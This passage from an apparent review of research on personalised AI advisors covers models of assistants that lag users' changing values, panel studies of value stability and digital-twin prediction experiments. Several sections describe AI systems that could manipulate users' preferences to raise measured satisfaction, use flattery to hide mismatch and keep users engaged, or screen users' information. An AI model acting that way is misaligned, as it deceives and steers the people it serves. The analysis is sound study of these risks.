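In the models described so far, the person's values stay the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, from Google DeepMind, models what happens when values change and an assistant learns them with a delay. It represents values as positions in a space, with similar values close together. V is the position of the user's values, and M is the assistant's model of them. E, the "environment", is the position that would serve the user best under present social conditions. For the accountant, V might be the importance she gives to time with her children, M the advisor's estimate of it, and E the importance that would serve her best as they grow up.

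At each step, M and V change as follows:

new M = M + λ(V – M)

new V = V + α(M – V) + w(E – V)

The assistant's updating speed, λ, is the share of the gap between its model and the user's values that it closes at each step. The user's learning rate, w, is the share of her distance from E that she closes through experience. The assistant's pull on the user, α, represents the effect of regularly talking to an assistant that treats her as the person she used to be. The full model also includes the influence of other people and some random exploration.

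Suppose that E drifts at a constant speed of v per step. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each trailing E by a fixed distance. The assistant moves by λ times its gap from the user, so for it to keep pace, that gap must be v/λ. It therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. To advance by v in spite of this, she needs a forward pull of v + αv/λ. Her forward pull is w times her distance from E, so that distance is

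lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

The table gives the lag for w = 0.05, the paper's default.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20v | – |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40v | 50v |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120v | 130v |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40v | 42v |

A user with a lag of 20v holds the values that suited conditions 20 steps ago. If a step were a month, her values would be 20 months out of date without an assistant, and ten years out of date with one that pulled strongly and updated slowly. The last row shows that faster updating can offset a stronger pull, because the user's lag depends only on w and the ratio of α to λ.

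The paper also assumes that users delegate some tasks to the assistant, which carries them out according to M. According to Theorem 4.1, under a steady drift, the combined loss from the user's and the assistant's distance from E rises with every increase in the pull α. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ whatever the value of α, so users delegate equally often, but both fall further behind E as α rises. The best pull is therefore as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from the model's design, since the assistant can influence its user's values only by drawing them towards M and never gives the user useful information about E.

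An assistant could slow its user further by controlling what she learns. In an extension of the model, the user gets part of her picture of present conditions from M instead of E. If she gets half of it from M, the lag at α = λ = 0.1 rises from 40v to 90v. Gwern's guardian angel might have this effect by screening its user's messages.

In another extension, social norms follow users' average values, so the delay affects society as a whole. If norms adjust to users at the same rate as users learn (0.05), E drifts at half the speed that outside forces alone would give it, even with no pull from assistants. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it drifts at a seventh of that speed. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

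### Sudden changes and the trust trap

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also simulates sudden changes in E, by default with 1,000 users who each have an assistant, and measures how long average utility takes to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery takes longer as α rises, and is especially slow when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1.

In a smaller simulation, E jumps a long way at step 30 and the run ends at step 150. Users with α = 0.1 recover quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remain far from E, which the paper describes as a persistent state. But the paper proves that the effects of a single shock fade for any positive values of α, λ and w. With the default w and λ and no further drift, the equations imply that about 6% of the gap would remain 120 steps after the jump at α = 0.1, and about 37% at α = 0.5. Users with α = 0.5 would probably have recovered too in a longer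 run. In this model, value lock-in is a long delay that becomes permanent only if conditions keep changing.

The users with α = 0.5 also keep using their assistants throughout, which the paper calls a "trust trap". In the model, people stop using an assistant when M differs from V, however far both are from E. At the default settings, the probability of use is exp(–5d²), where d is the distance between M and V. If the default drift of 0.002 per step always went in the same direction, then with λ = 0.1, d would be 0.02 and the probability of use would be 99.8%. This would be true at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, although the user's lag would be three times as large at α = 0.5.

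Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the difference between M and V. At a distance of 0.5, the probability of use would be 29% without flattery, but 88% if flattery cancelled 90% of the distance's effect. Real users can also judge an advisor by its results, which the model leaves out. The accountant might stop consulting her advisor if she kept following its advice and regretting it, even if it described her perfectly.

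### How far the results depend on the assumptions

In the model, E is the better target by definition, because a user's utility falls as she moves away from it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* concedes that some social changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that in such cases an assistant tied to the user's older values might protect her.

The same could be true of a fad. Suppose that E jumps by one unit, stays there for 20 steps and then returns. With w = 0.05, a user without an assistant would cover 64% of the distance before the fad ended, while a user with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 would cover only 20%. She would also take longer to come back, and the total distance from original values, summed over every step, is the same for both users. The assistant therefore helps if large departures do disproportionate harm, as when someone leaves a marriage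 or a career during a fad and can't return.

The model also assumes that M always trails the user, because the assistant learns only from values she has already held. If M equalled E, the assistant would pull her toward E, and her lag would be v/(w + α). With w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is 6.7v, compared with 20v without the assistant. Theorem 4.1 would then no longer hold, since a stronger pull would reduce the lag.

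An advisor that aims at the user's aspirational self might bring some of this benefit, if her aspiration lies in the direction that would serve her best. The paper doesn't model such an advisor, but one of its extensions adds a fixed set of developer-defined values that attracts M. The same equation could represent a fixed description of the user's aspirational self. If that description attracts M as strongly as her present values do, α and λ are both 0.1, and E isn't moving, she would end up halfway between E and the description.

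Whether that is conservative depends on how old the user's description of their aspirational self is. If the accountant wrote at twenty-five that she wanted to become a partner in her firm, an advisor that never revised this aim would still be steering her towards it at forty. An ordinary assistant eventually learns a user's new values once they have settled, but this one never would. Lang's requirement that users can revise their aspirational self is therefore essential.

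The paper's values for α are assumptions, not measurements. The default of 0.1 is twice the user's learning rate, so over the same distance the assistant pulls her twice as hard as everything she learns from experience. If α were 0.005, with λ still at 0.1, the lag would be 21v instead of 40v, and the problem would hardly matter. The paper cites experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, but in one of them the model weakened conspiracy beliefs that people already held, which is evidence of influence but not of a pull towards the past.

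The pull is also the same however much someone uses the assistant. The paper first gives a general equation in which influence depends on use, but then replaces it with the constant α, so simulated users who have almost stopped using their assistants are pulled as strongly as before. If α fell as use fell, the effect would be weaker for these users, but not for those in the trust trap, who keep using their assistants.

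The paper's remedy is to let α and λ vary. In the first variant, α falls when the user is far from E and returns to normal as she catches up. She can then adapt, but M stays near her old values, so the assistant pulls her back once α rises again. In the second variant, λ also rises while she is far from E, so M keeps up with her.

Both variants use the user's distance from E as an input, which requires information about what she ought to value. The paper accepts that a real system would need a substitute for this information. An advisor could use signs of strain, such as regret or repeated disagreement with its advice, but a user who is excusing a lapse might show the same signs. The variants would also weaken the assistant's restraining effect during a fad, when it might be useful. The paper adds that very fast updating could make the system swing back and forth.

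### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for if it knows everything the earlier models leave uncertain. They assume it knows all the preferences a person could come to have and how its own actions would lead to each one. Even then, they find no aim without a serious drawback.

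One of their examples resembles Lang's vegetarian. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and present preferences, but it may also have helped produce the present ones. If its designers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health because that was easier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

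Carroll and colleagues give the person a separate reward function for each state of mind, so the same action can get different scores depending on which function is used. They then compare eight ways of choosing which function to use.

| What the system tries to do | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
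| Satisfy the person she is at the end | It can persuade her of anything, as long as she approves afterwards |
| Satisfy the person she was at the start | It can lock in old preferences and make her later selves miserable |
| Satisfy the preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve them further, and may still influence her badly |
| Satisfy her at each moment, but leave the natural course of her preferences unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
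| Satisfy her at the next step only | It ignores later harm, and is less capable |
| Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still push her away from it |
| Act only if every possible self would be at least as well off as without the system | Inaction may be the only option left |

The first problem is clearest in the case of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first step scores –100, but then he comes to like them, and each later step scores 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each step will convert him. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but it would encourage clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

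Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him and will draw him back if he loses interest. Regularly asking him for his current preferences may not help, since by then he may just confirm the old ones. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and Lang fears the same result from an advisor that always holds people to their past values.

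A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he needs encouragement to pursue it. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that judged outcomes by his initial ambition would get him to become a poet and then keep him writing, even though every further step scored –10 by his new preferences. An advisor that follows a user's original values could therefore leave the user with values that oppose them.

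The rule that every possible self must benefit is the safest for the user, but it rules out converting Bob, along with much of what people want from a teacher or therapist. The rule also depends on what would happen if the system did nothing. If an advisor stays silent about the accountant's job offer, her manager, her mother and the recruiter will still influence her. Silence doesn't keep her values fixed, so the rule is cautious but not necessarily conservative in the sense used here.

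Carroll and colleagues observe that the same scores can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose Bob hated running but would come to love it after one miserable outing. The scores could again be –100 and then 100, but few people would object to a friend who persuaded him to try. Because the scores don't distinguish the two cases, the designer has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could learn to make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help friends whose wishes change.

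Their model also can't directly represent a person's preferences about which preferences to have, though Lang's advisor would rely on them. It includes only states of mind the person could actually reach, which may exclude the self she aspires to be. If Bob had asked for help learning to enjoy running, his request would be a reason to influence him that the conspiracy case lacks. But Alice also asked for help in advance, and now she wants to withdraw the request.

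## Surveys of how far people's values change

The charge of spurious stability depends on how much people's values change. If the accountant cares about the same things at forty-five as she did at thirty-five, an advisor that assumes so is right. Mathematical models of drifting values can't settle this, because their designers choose the speed of the drift. Psychologists and sociologists have tried to measure the change with panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions over several years.

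### Three measures of change

Most of the studies of values use a list drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate how important each of ten values is to them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to them) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Schwartz groups security, conformity and tradition together as "conservation" values. The term describes a person's own values, not whether her advisor is conservative.

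Researchers measure change in these ratings in three ways:

- Change in the average is a rise or fall in a whole group's mean rating of a value.
- Change in rank order is a change in how people compare with one another. If those who cared most about security in 2010 still care most in 2020, the correlation between the two years is close to 1. If the earlier order reveals nothing about the later one, it is 0.
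- Change within one person is a change in her own ranking of her values, such as achievement dropping below benevolence.

These measures can give different results. If everyone in a group came to rate security two points higher, the average would rise and the rank order would stay the same, but security might overtake achievement in many people's own rankings. An average can also hide changes in individuals. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) compare this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height barely changes although each lift keeps moving.

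An advisor mainly needs information about change within one person, because it has to assess whether the accountant still puts her children before her career. Even the correlation between her earlier and later rankings can be high despite an important change. If she ranks nine values and later swaps only the top two, the correlation is 0.98, but that swap could decide whether she should take the new job.

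### Change and noise

People also answer inconsistently when their values haven't changed. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question, but one time in ten gives the opposite answer because of a passing mood or a lapse of attention. A person's answers from two sittings will agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which happens 82% of the time. A researcher who counted every disagreement as a change of mind would wrongly conclude that 18% of people had changed their views.

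Longer intervals between sittings help to separate real change from noise. If the errors are independent, noise alone gives 82% agreement whether the sittings are a week or ten years apart. If 5% of people also switched their real view each year, agreement would be 79% after one year and 61% after ten. Asking the question three times at each sitting and taking the majority answer also helps, and with no real change would raise agreement from 82% to 95%.

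The repeated kidney dilemmas in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* give an idea of how large the noise can be. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should get a kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features varied. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants chose their usual patient about 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on any two occasions only about 76% of the time.

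Haste and accidental selections explain little of this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when a model of their own priorities scored the two patients similarly, so some of them may have been almost indifferent.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, and the paper takes the lower figure for real participants as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated participants never made a mistake, so random errors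 by real participants could also explain the gap. The 73% figure isn't quite comparable either, because the models of different people drew on all of each participant's sessions. Still, an advisor that learned someone's priorities from sixty decisions on one day would have an unreliable model of that person.

### Panel studies of basic values

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, report all three measures for the same people. They followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Average ratings changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation. The oldest generation's averages didn't change.

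Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found that people's average values kept changing until about age 40 in two German panels. One panel followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other 19,566 people from the general population for 26 years. With age, people gave more importance to helping others and to conservation values, and less to success and power.

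Rank order has been the more common measure. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities "highly stable", except that women's conservation values became less stable after 50. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers a younger group.

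| Study | Participants | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* | Adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Aged 20–28 | First 4 years | 0.69 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Same people | Next 4 years | 0.77 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | Aged 16–84 | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
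| Leijen and colleagues | Same people | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

The Dutch correlations are low, probably mostly because of noise in the answers. If the answers contained no noise and every change lasted, the correlation over twelve years would be about 0.02, the product of the correlations for the six intervals between surveys, but it is actually 0.44.

A rough calculation can separate noise from change. It assumes that noise multiplies every correlation by the same factor, n, and that people's underlying values have the same correlation, s, across each of the six intervals. Then n × s = 0.533 and n × s⁶ = 0.441. Dividing the second equation by the first gives s⁵ = 0.827, so s is about 0.96 and n about 0.55. The underlying correlation over twelve years, s⁶, is then about 0.80. If ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 80% of those who cared more than average about a value in 2008 still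 did so in 2020, compared with the 65% implied by the raw answers.

On this estimate, an advisor that assumed no change for twelve years would put about one person in five on the wrong side of the average for a typical value. Many of them would have started close to the average, so the error would often be small. The estimate may also overstate stability, because misreading a question the same way every time counts as stability.

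The stability of people's values varied considerably with age. The twelve-year correlation was 0.47 for baby boomers but 0.34 for Millennials. Across the whole sample, self-direction was the most stable value (0.48) and power the least (0.38). Among Millennials, however, self-direction had one of the lowest correlations (0.27), and only benevolence and achievement were lower (both 0.25). An advisor therefore can't use the same list of stable values for users of every age.

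Results for change within one person vary even more. When Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and 2020, half the correlations were above 0.70, but a quarter were below 0.47. Among Millennials, the median was 0.51. These figures make individuals look more stable than they are, because most people rate benevolence highly and power low, so even two strangers' rankings would be somewhat alike. In the study of adolescents, the average correlation was 0.66 for whole profiles, but 0.45 for what was distinctive about each person. An advisor that always predicted that its user valued benevolence above power would usually be right, even if it had inferred little about that particular user.

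Real changes in a person's values may be distinguishable from noise because related values change too. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies in which a rise in one value went with slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. If the accountant had become less ambitious, for example, she would probably care less about power as well as achievement, and more about benevolence. An advisor that detected all these shifts would have better reason to revise its model than if only one rating had changed.

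### Lasting updates or a settled level

Sociologists have asked the same question about attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts. In one, people update their views in response to new information, and the changes last. In the other, early experience gives people settled dispositions that they return to after any temporary change.

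Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by interviewing the same people three times. Suppose a woman opposes a policy at the first interview and supports it at the second. If she has updated her view, her second answer is the better guide to her third. If her view is settled, the first answer is as good a guide as the second, because both reflect the same disposition plus some temporary influence.

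Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people's dispositions are settled, using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of Americans three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They describe the results as complex, but somewhat more consistent with settled dispositions. This favours an advisor that takes a person's older choices into account.

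*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that research on settled dispositions may miss important changes because it follows people for only four years, and few people marry, have a first child or retire in any four-year period. The paper also says this research conflicts with growing evidence from longer panels that people change after major life transitions.

A constant average also doesn't prove that someone has a conviction, because a person who had never formed an opinion and answered at random would show no lasting change either. The dissertation *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* uses 544 questions from ten panels to examine whether people report durable opinions or construct their answers on the spot.

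### Whether people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people can't foresee how their values will change. If they could, they could warn their advisors. In their research on values, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68, recruited through the website of a French television programme, rated ten basic values as they currently saw them. They were then randomly assigned to rate the values either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

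People predicted less change over the coming decade than people ten years older remembered over the past one. The difference shrank with age but remained among people over fifty. In another experiment, participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

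Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that these studies didn't follow anyone over time, so the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. He adds that if people expect to change but don't know in which direction, their best prediction is no change.

For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with an American panel. The agreement between the panel's ratings ten years apart was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between people's current and remembered ratings and well below the 0.65 between their current and predicted ratings. They concluded that people remembered change fairly accurately but predicted it poorly. But noise from two separate sittings lowers the panel's figure, whereas people gave their current and remembered ratings in one sitting. People may therefore have remembered more change than they had undergone. Quoidbach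 and colleagues did not compare their results for values with a panel.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. It measured personality, the ten basic values and, in the second group, performance on a quiz. Averaged over all the measures, the change participants predicted was 0.72 standard deviations smaller than the change in their answers, and the change they remembered was 0.51 standard deviations smaller. The largest errors came from people whose ratings fell, because most people had expected to improve.

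Noise complicates this result as well. Suppose someone's values don't change, but each time she rates one she is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. Her two ratings of the same value will differ by 0.89 points on average, so she will seem to have underestimated her change even though she correctly predicted none. Molouki and colleagues found the general pattern on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire, which was more reliable than their five-item one. This exception is what one would expect if noise produced part of the effect.

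Researchers have had a similar dispute about life satisfaction. Quoidbach and colleagues defended the existence of the illusion in 2020 with data from the same American panel, in which people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, reply that the average gap was small, with an actual change of 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 10. By their count, 36% of people expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Life satisfaction is not a value, so neither side's figures apply directly to changes in values.

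More recent work suggests that only some groups show this tendency. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* found that British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and the participants rated personality traits as changing less than almost all the others. But in eight panels with 166,971 people, average trait levels changed about as much as self-esteem, income and life satisfaction, and often more.

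These studies don't establish how badly people predict their own values, but they give an advisor reason to discount a user's assurance that she will always feel as she does now. Her description of the person she wants to become is evidence of what she hopes for, but it is no better as a forecast, because people tend to expect improvement and overlook decline.

### When to trust an old record

An advisor is most justified in relying on old evidence when the user is over forty, her circumstances have changed little, and the evidence concerns a broad priority such as self-direction. The Dutch results suggest that such evidence can remain useful for a decade or more. For a user in her teens or twenties, evidence more than a few years old deserves much less weight, because average values are still shifting at that age and how one person's priorities compare with another's is less stable.

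Schwartz suggests that adults' values may change because of wars, economic crises, pandemics, physical decline, and personal events such as leaving school, marrying, becoming a parent and retiring. Leijen and colleagues note that researchers have also studied immigration, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Panel averages combine people who have been through such events with people who haven't, so they probably overstate how well an old record describes someone who has just had a child. Because parenthood is a transformative experience, the user may not have foreseen the change herself.

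An event can also strengthen a value someone already holds. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe research on English police trainees suggesting that those who already considered certain values important were more likely to develop them further during training. After a major event, an advisor should therefore ask about the relevant values before discarding the old evidence.

A stable value can lead to different choices as circumstances change. The accountant might value benevolence equally before and after having children, but start refusing overtime once they need her at home. A model fitted to her earlier choices between pay and time would then be out of date, even though panel studies of abstract values would record no change.

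An advisor should be cautious about close decisions even when the evidence is recent, because people reversed their answers to the harder kidney dilemmas within two weeks. If the accountant found her twelve decisions hard and her second child was born partway through them, both facts make the decisions a poor basis for advice. The advisor would need to ask her what had changed before relying on either the eight decisions in which she chose pay or the four in which she chose time.

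## Experiments on predicting a person's choices

A model that is wrong about a person's values from the start will give them poor advice even if those values never change. To test a model's accuracy, researchers build it from some of a person's answers and check whether it predicts others that they withheld from it. Many answers are easy to guess, so the model's score needs to be compared with something. If 90% of people would hand in a lost wallet, a model that knew nothing about the accountant would probably be right to predict that she would too. Useful comparisons include the most common answer, a guess based on demographic details such as age and sex, a close relative's guess, and the person's own answers when they retake the survey.

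### Adjusting for inconsistent answers

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so that the model isn't penalised for missing answers the person doesn't repeat. Suppose the accountant answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A model that matches 68 of her original answers has an accuracy of 68% and an adjusted accuracy of 68/80 = 85%.

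Adjusted accuracy can make a model seem more personalised than it is. If the most common answer matches 60 of the accountant's answers, a model that gives everyone that answer has an adjusted accuracy of 75%. The model with an adjusted accuracy of 85% closes only 8 of the 20 points between the most common answer and her own consistency, or 40% of the gap.

Adjusted accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose every question has two options, and the accountant has a settled view on each but sometimes gives the other answer by mistake. If she repeats 80% of her answers, she must give her settled view about 89% of the time. A model that knew all her settled views would therefore match about 89% of her answers, and dividing that by 80% gives an adjusted accuracy of about 111%.

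### Simulations built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and their views on society, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model some information about each participant, but not the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would.

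*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in the original 2024 results, simulations built from interviews had an adjusted accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, compared with about 70% for simulations built from demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites 83% and 74% from a later version. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives their new results for the remaining 150 questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first, and the gap is the difference between the score for the most common answer and participants' own consistency.

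| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers | Adjusted accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while two hours of conversation closed half the gap. The simulations with the most information agreed with the participant more often (73% of the time) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%). This is good evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person from what she says about herself, which is one of the claims behind personalised advisors.

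Deleting 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A user who has written too little for fine-tuning could therefore give an advisor much of the information it needs in a conversation of about half an hour.

However, some of these successes reveal little about values. Participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and the model could infer the answer to about four in ten from what they said. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion, class and wellbeing, while participants' other survey answers predicted attitudes better.

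The results were very different for the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with someone who might not return the favour. The researchers measured each prediction's distance from the real choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 for simulations built from demographics and 0.29 for those built from interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Using interviews and surveys also made the simulations worse at identifying which participants would be more generous or cooperative than others.

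Much of the error came from the language model, because the simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most money, whoever they were simulating. The result therefore does not necessarily show a gap between people's values and their conduct, of the kind Lang's advisor is meant to narrow. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. An advisor that learned about the accountant only from conversation might likewise fail to learn how her values affect her choices about overtime.

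Outsiders cannot rebuild the simulations because the researchers have not released the interviews. After designing the study and collecting the data, Park and two co-authors founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

### Digital twins in familiar and new situations

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took each person about 2.4 hours in total. They then gave a language model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came mainly from well-known experiments on errors of judgement. Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that predicts 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%.

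The twins scored 71.7% on average and participants' own repeat answers scored 81.7%. Dividing the first score by the second gives an adjusted accuracy of 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% after the same adjustment. These figures include credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with the share of matching answers in Park and colleagues' experiment.

On some questions, the twins' errors went in a consistent direction. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. About 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. An advisor with this fault would give partly generic advice, drawn from the language model's own tendencies, and present it as based on the user's values.

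Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They then compared twins built from all of a person's earlier answers with models that had less information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
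|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Once the model had the demographic details, adding hundreds of personal answers made no significant difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will give higher or lower answers than other people, but a correlation of 0.20 is low. If answers follow a bell curve, the twin puts about 56% of people on the right side of the average, compared with 50% by chance.

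Peng and colleagues give an example in which correlation improves while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and is wrong by one point each time. Their twins predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still wrong by one point each time. An advisor with the same limitation might correctly infer that the accountant cares about her free time more than most people do, but not whether she cares enough to turn down the job.

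The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views that were not moderate. People with unusual values would therefore probably get the least personal advice, although they have the most to gain from an alternative to generic advisors. The researchers also tried newer language models and a version fine-tuned on the dataset, but the best correlation was 0.23.

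Park and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about predicting individuals than Peng and colleagues did. Their newer language model may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because their 2024 simulations already did better with interviews than with demographics. The questions probably matter more, since the General Social Survey covers opinions and circumstances often connected with what someone has already told an interviewer, whereas Peng and colleagues put people in unfamiliar situations.

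Kinzinger and Hartmann's results fit this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from a German panel survey that had asked each person more than 900 questions in 2023 alone, and tested the twins on 183 withheld questions. With the same credit for near misses, the best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, which would correctly place about 70% of people above or below the average. Predicting one part of a survey from the rest seems much easier than predicting what someone will do in a new situation. People often want advice about new situations, so the weaker results are probably the better guide to how an advisor would perform.

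A developer could hide this weakness by reporting averages. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged, even though the accountant's twin might now be giving a retired farmer's answers. In their tests, twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and fuller personal data improved some scores but did not reliably solve the problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about predicting personality from people's writing, where models with low average error often made nearly the same prediction for everyone.

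These experiments compare predictions with answers from about the same period of a person's life, so they don't test for spurious stability. A direct test would need answers from the same people years later, which a long-running panel such as the German one could provide.

### Individual moral decisions

In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues modelled people's decisions about everyday moral dilemmas. Each of 200 participants answered yes or no to 300 dilemmas, including 10 with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention. The researchers trained a group model on the answers of 120 participants, using BERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind current chatbots. They then trained a separate copy for each participant on about 200 of that person's answers.

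The individual models correctly predicted 63.4% of participants' answers, compared with 60.2% for the group model and the 50% expected from guessing. Around 200 recorded decisions improved accuracy by about three percentage points, which suggests that an advisor with twelve may do little better than a group model. The individual models did better than the group model on the dilemmas that divided people most, and slightly worse on the others. Deng and colleagues don't report how often participants would have repeated their own answers, so it is unclear how much better any model could have done.

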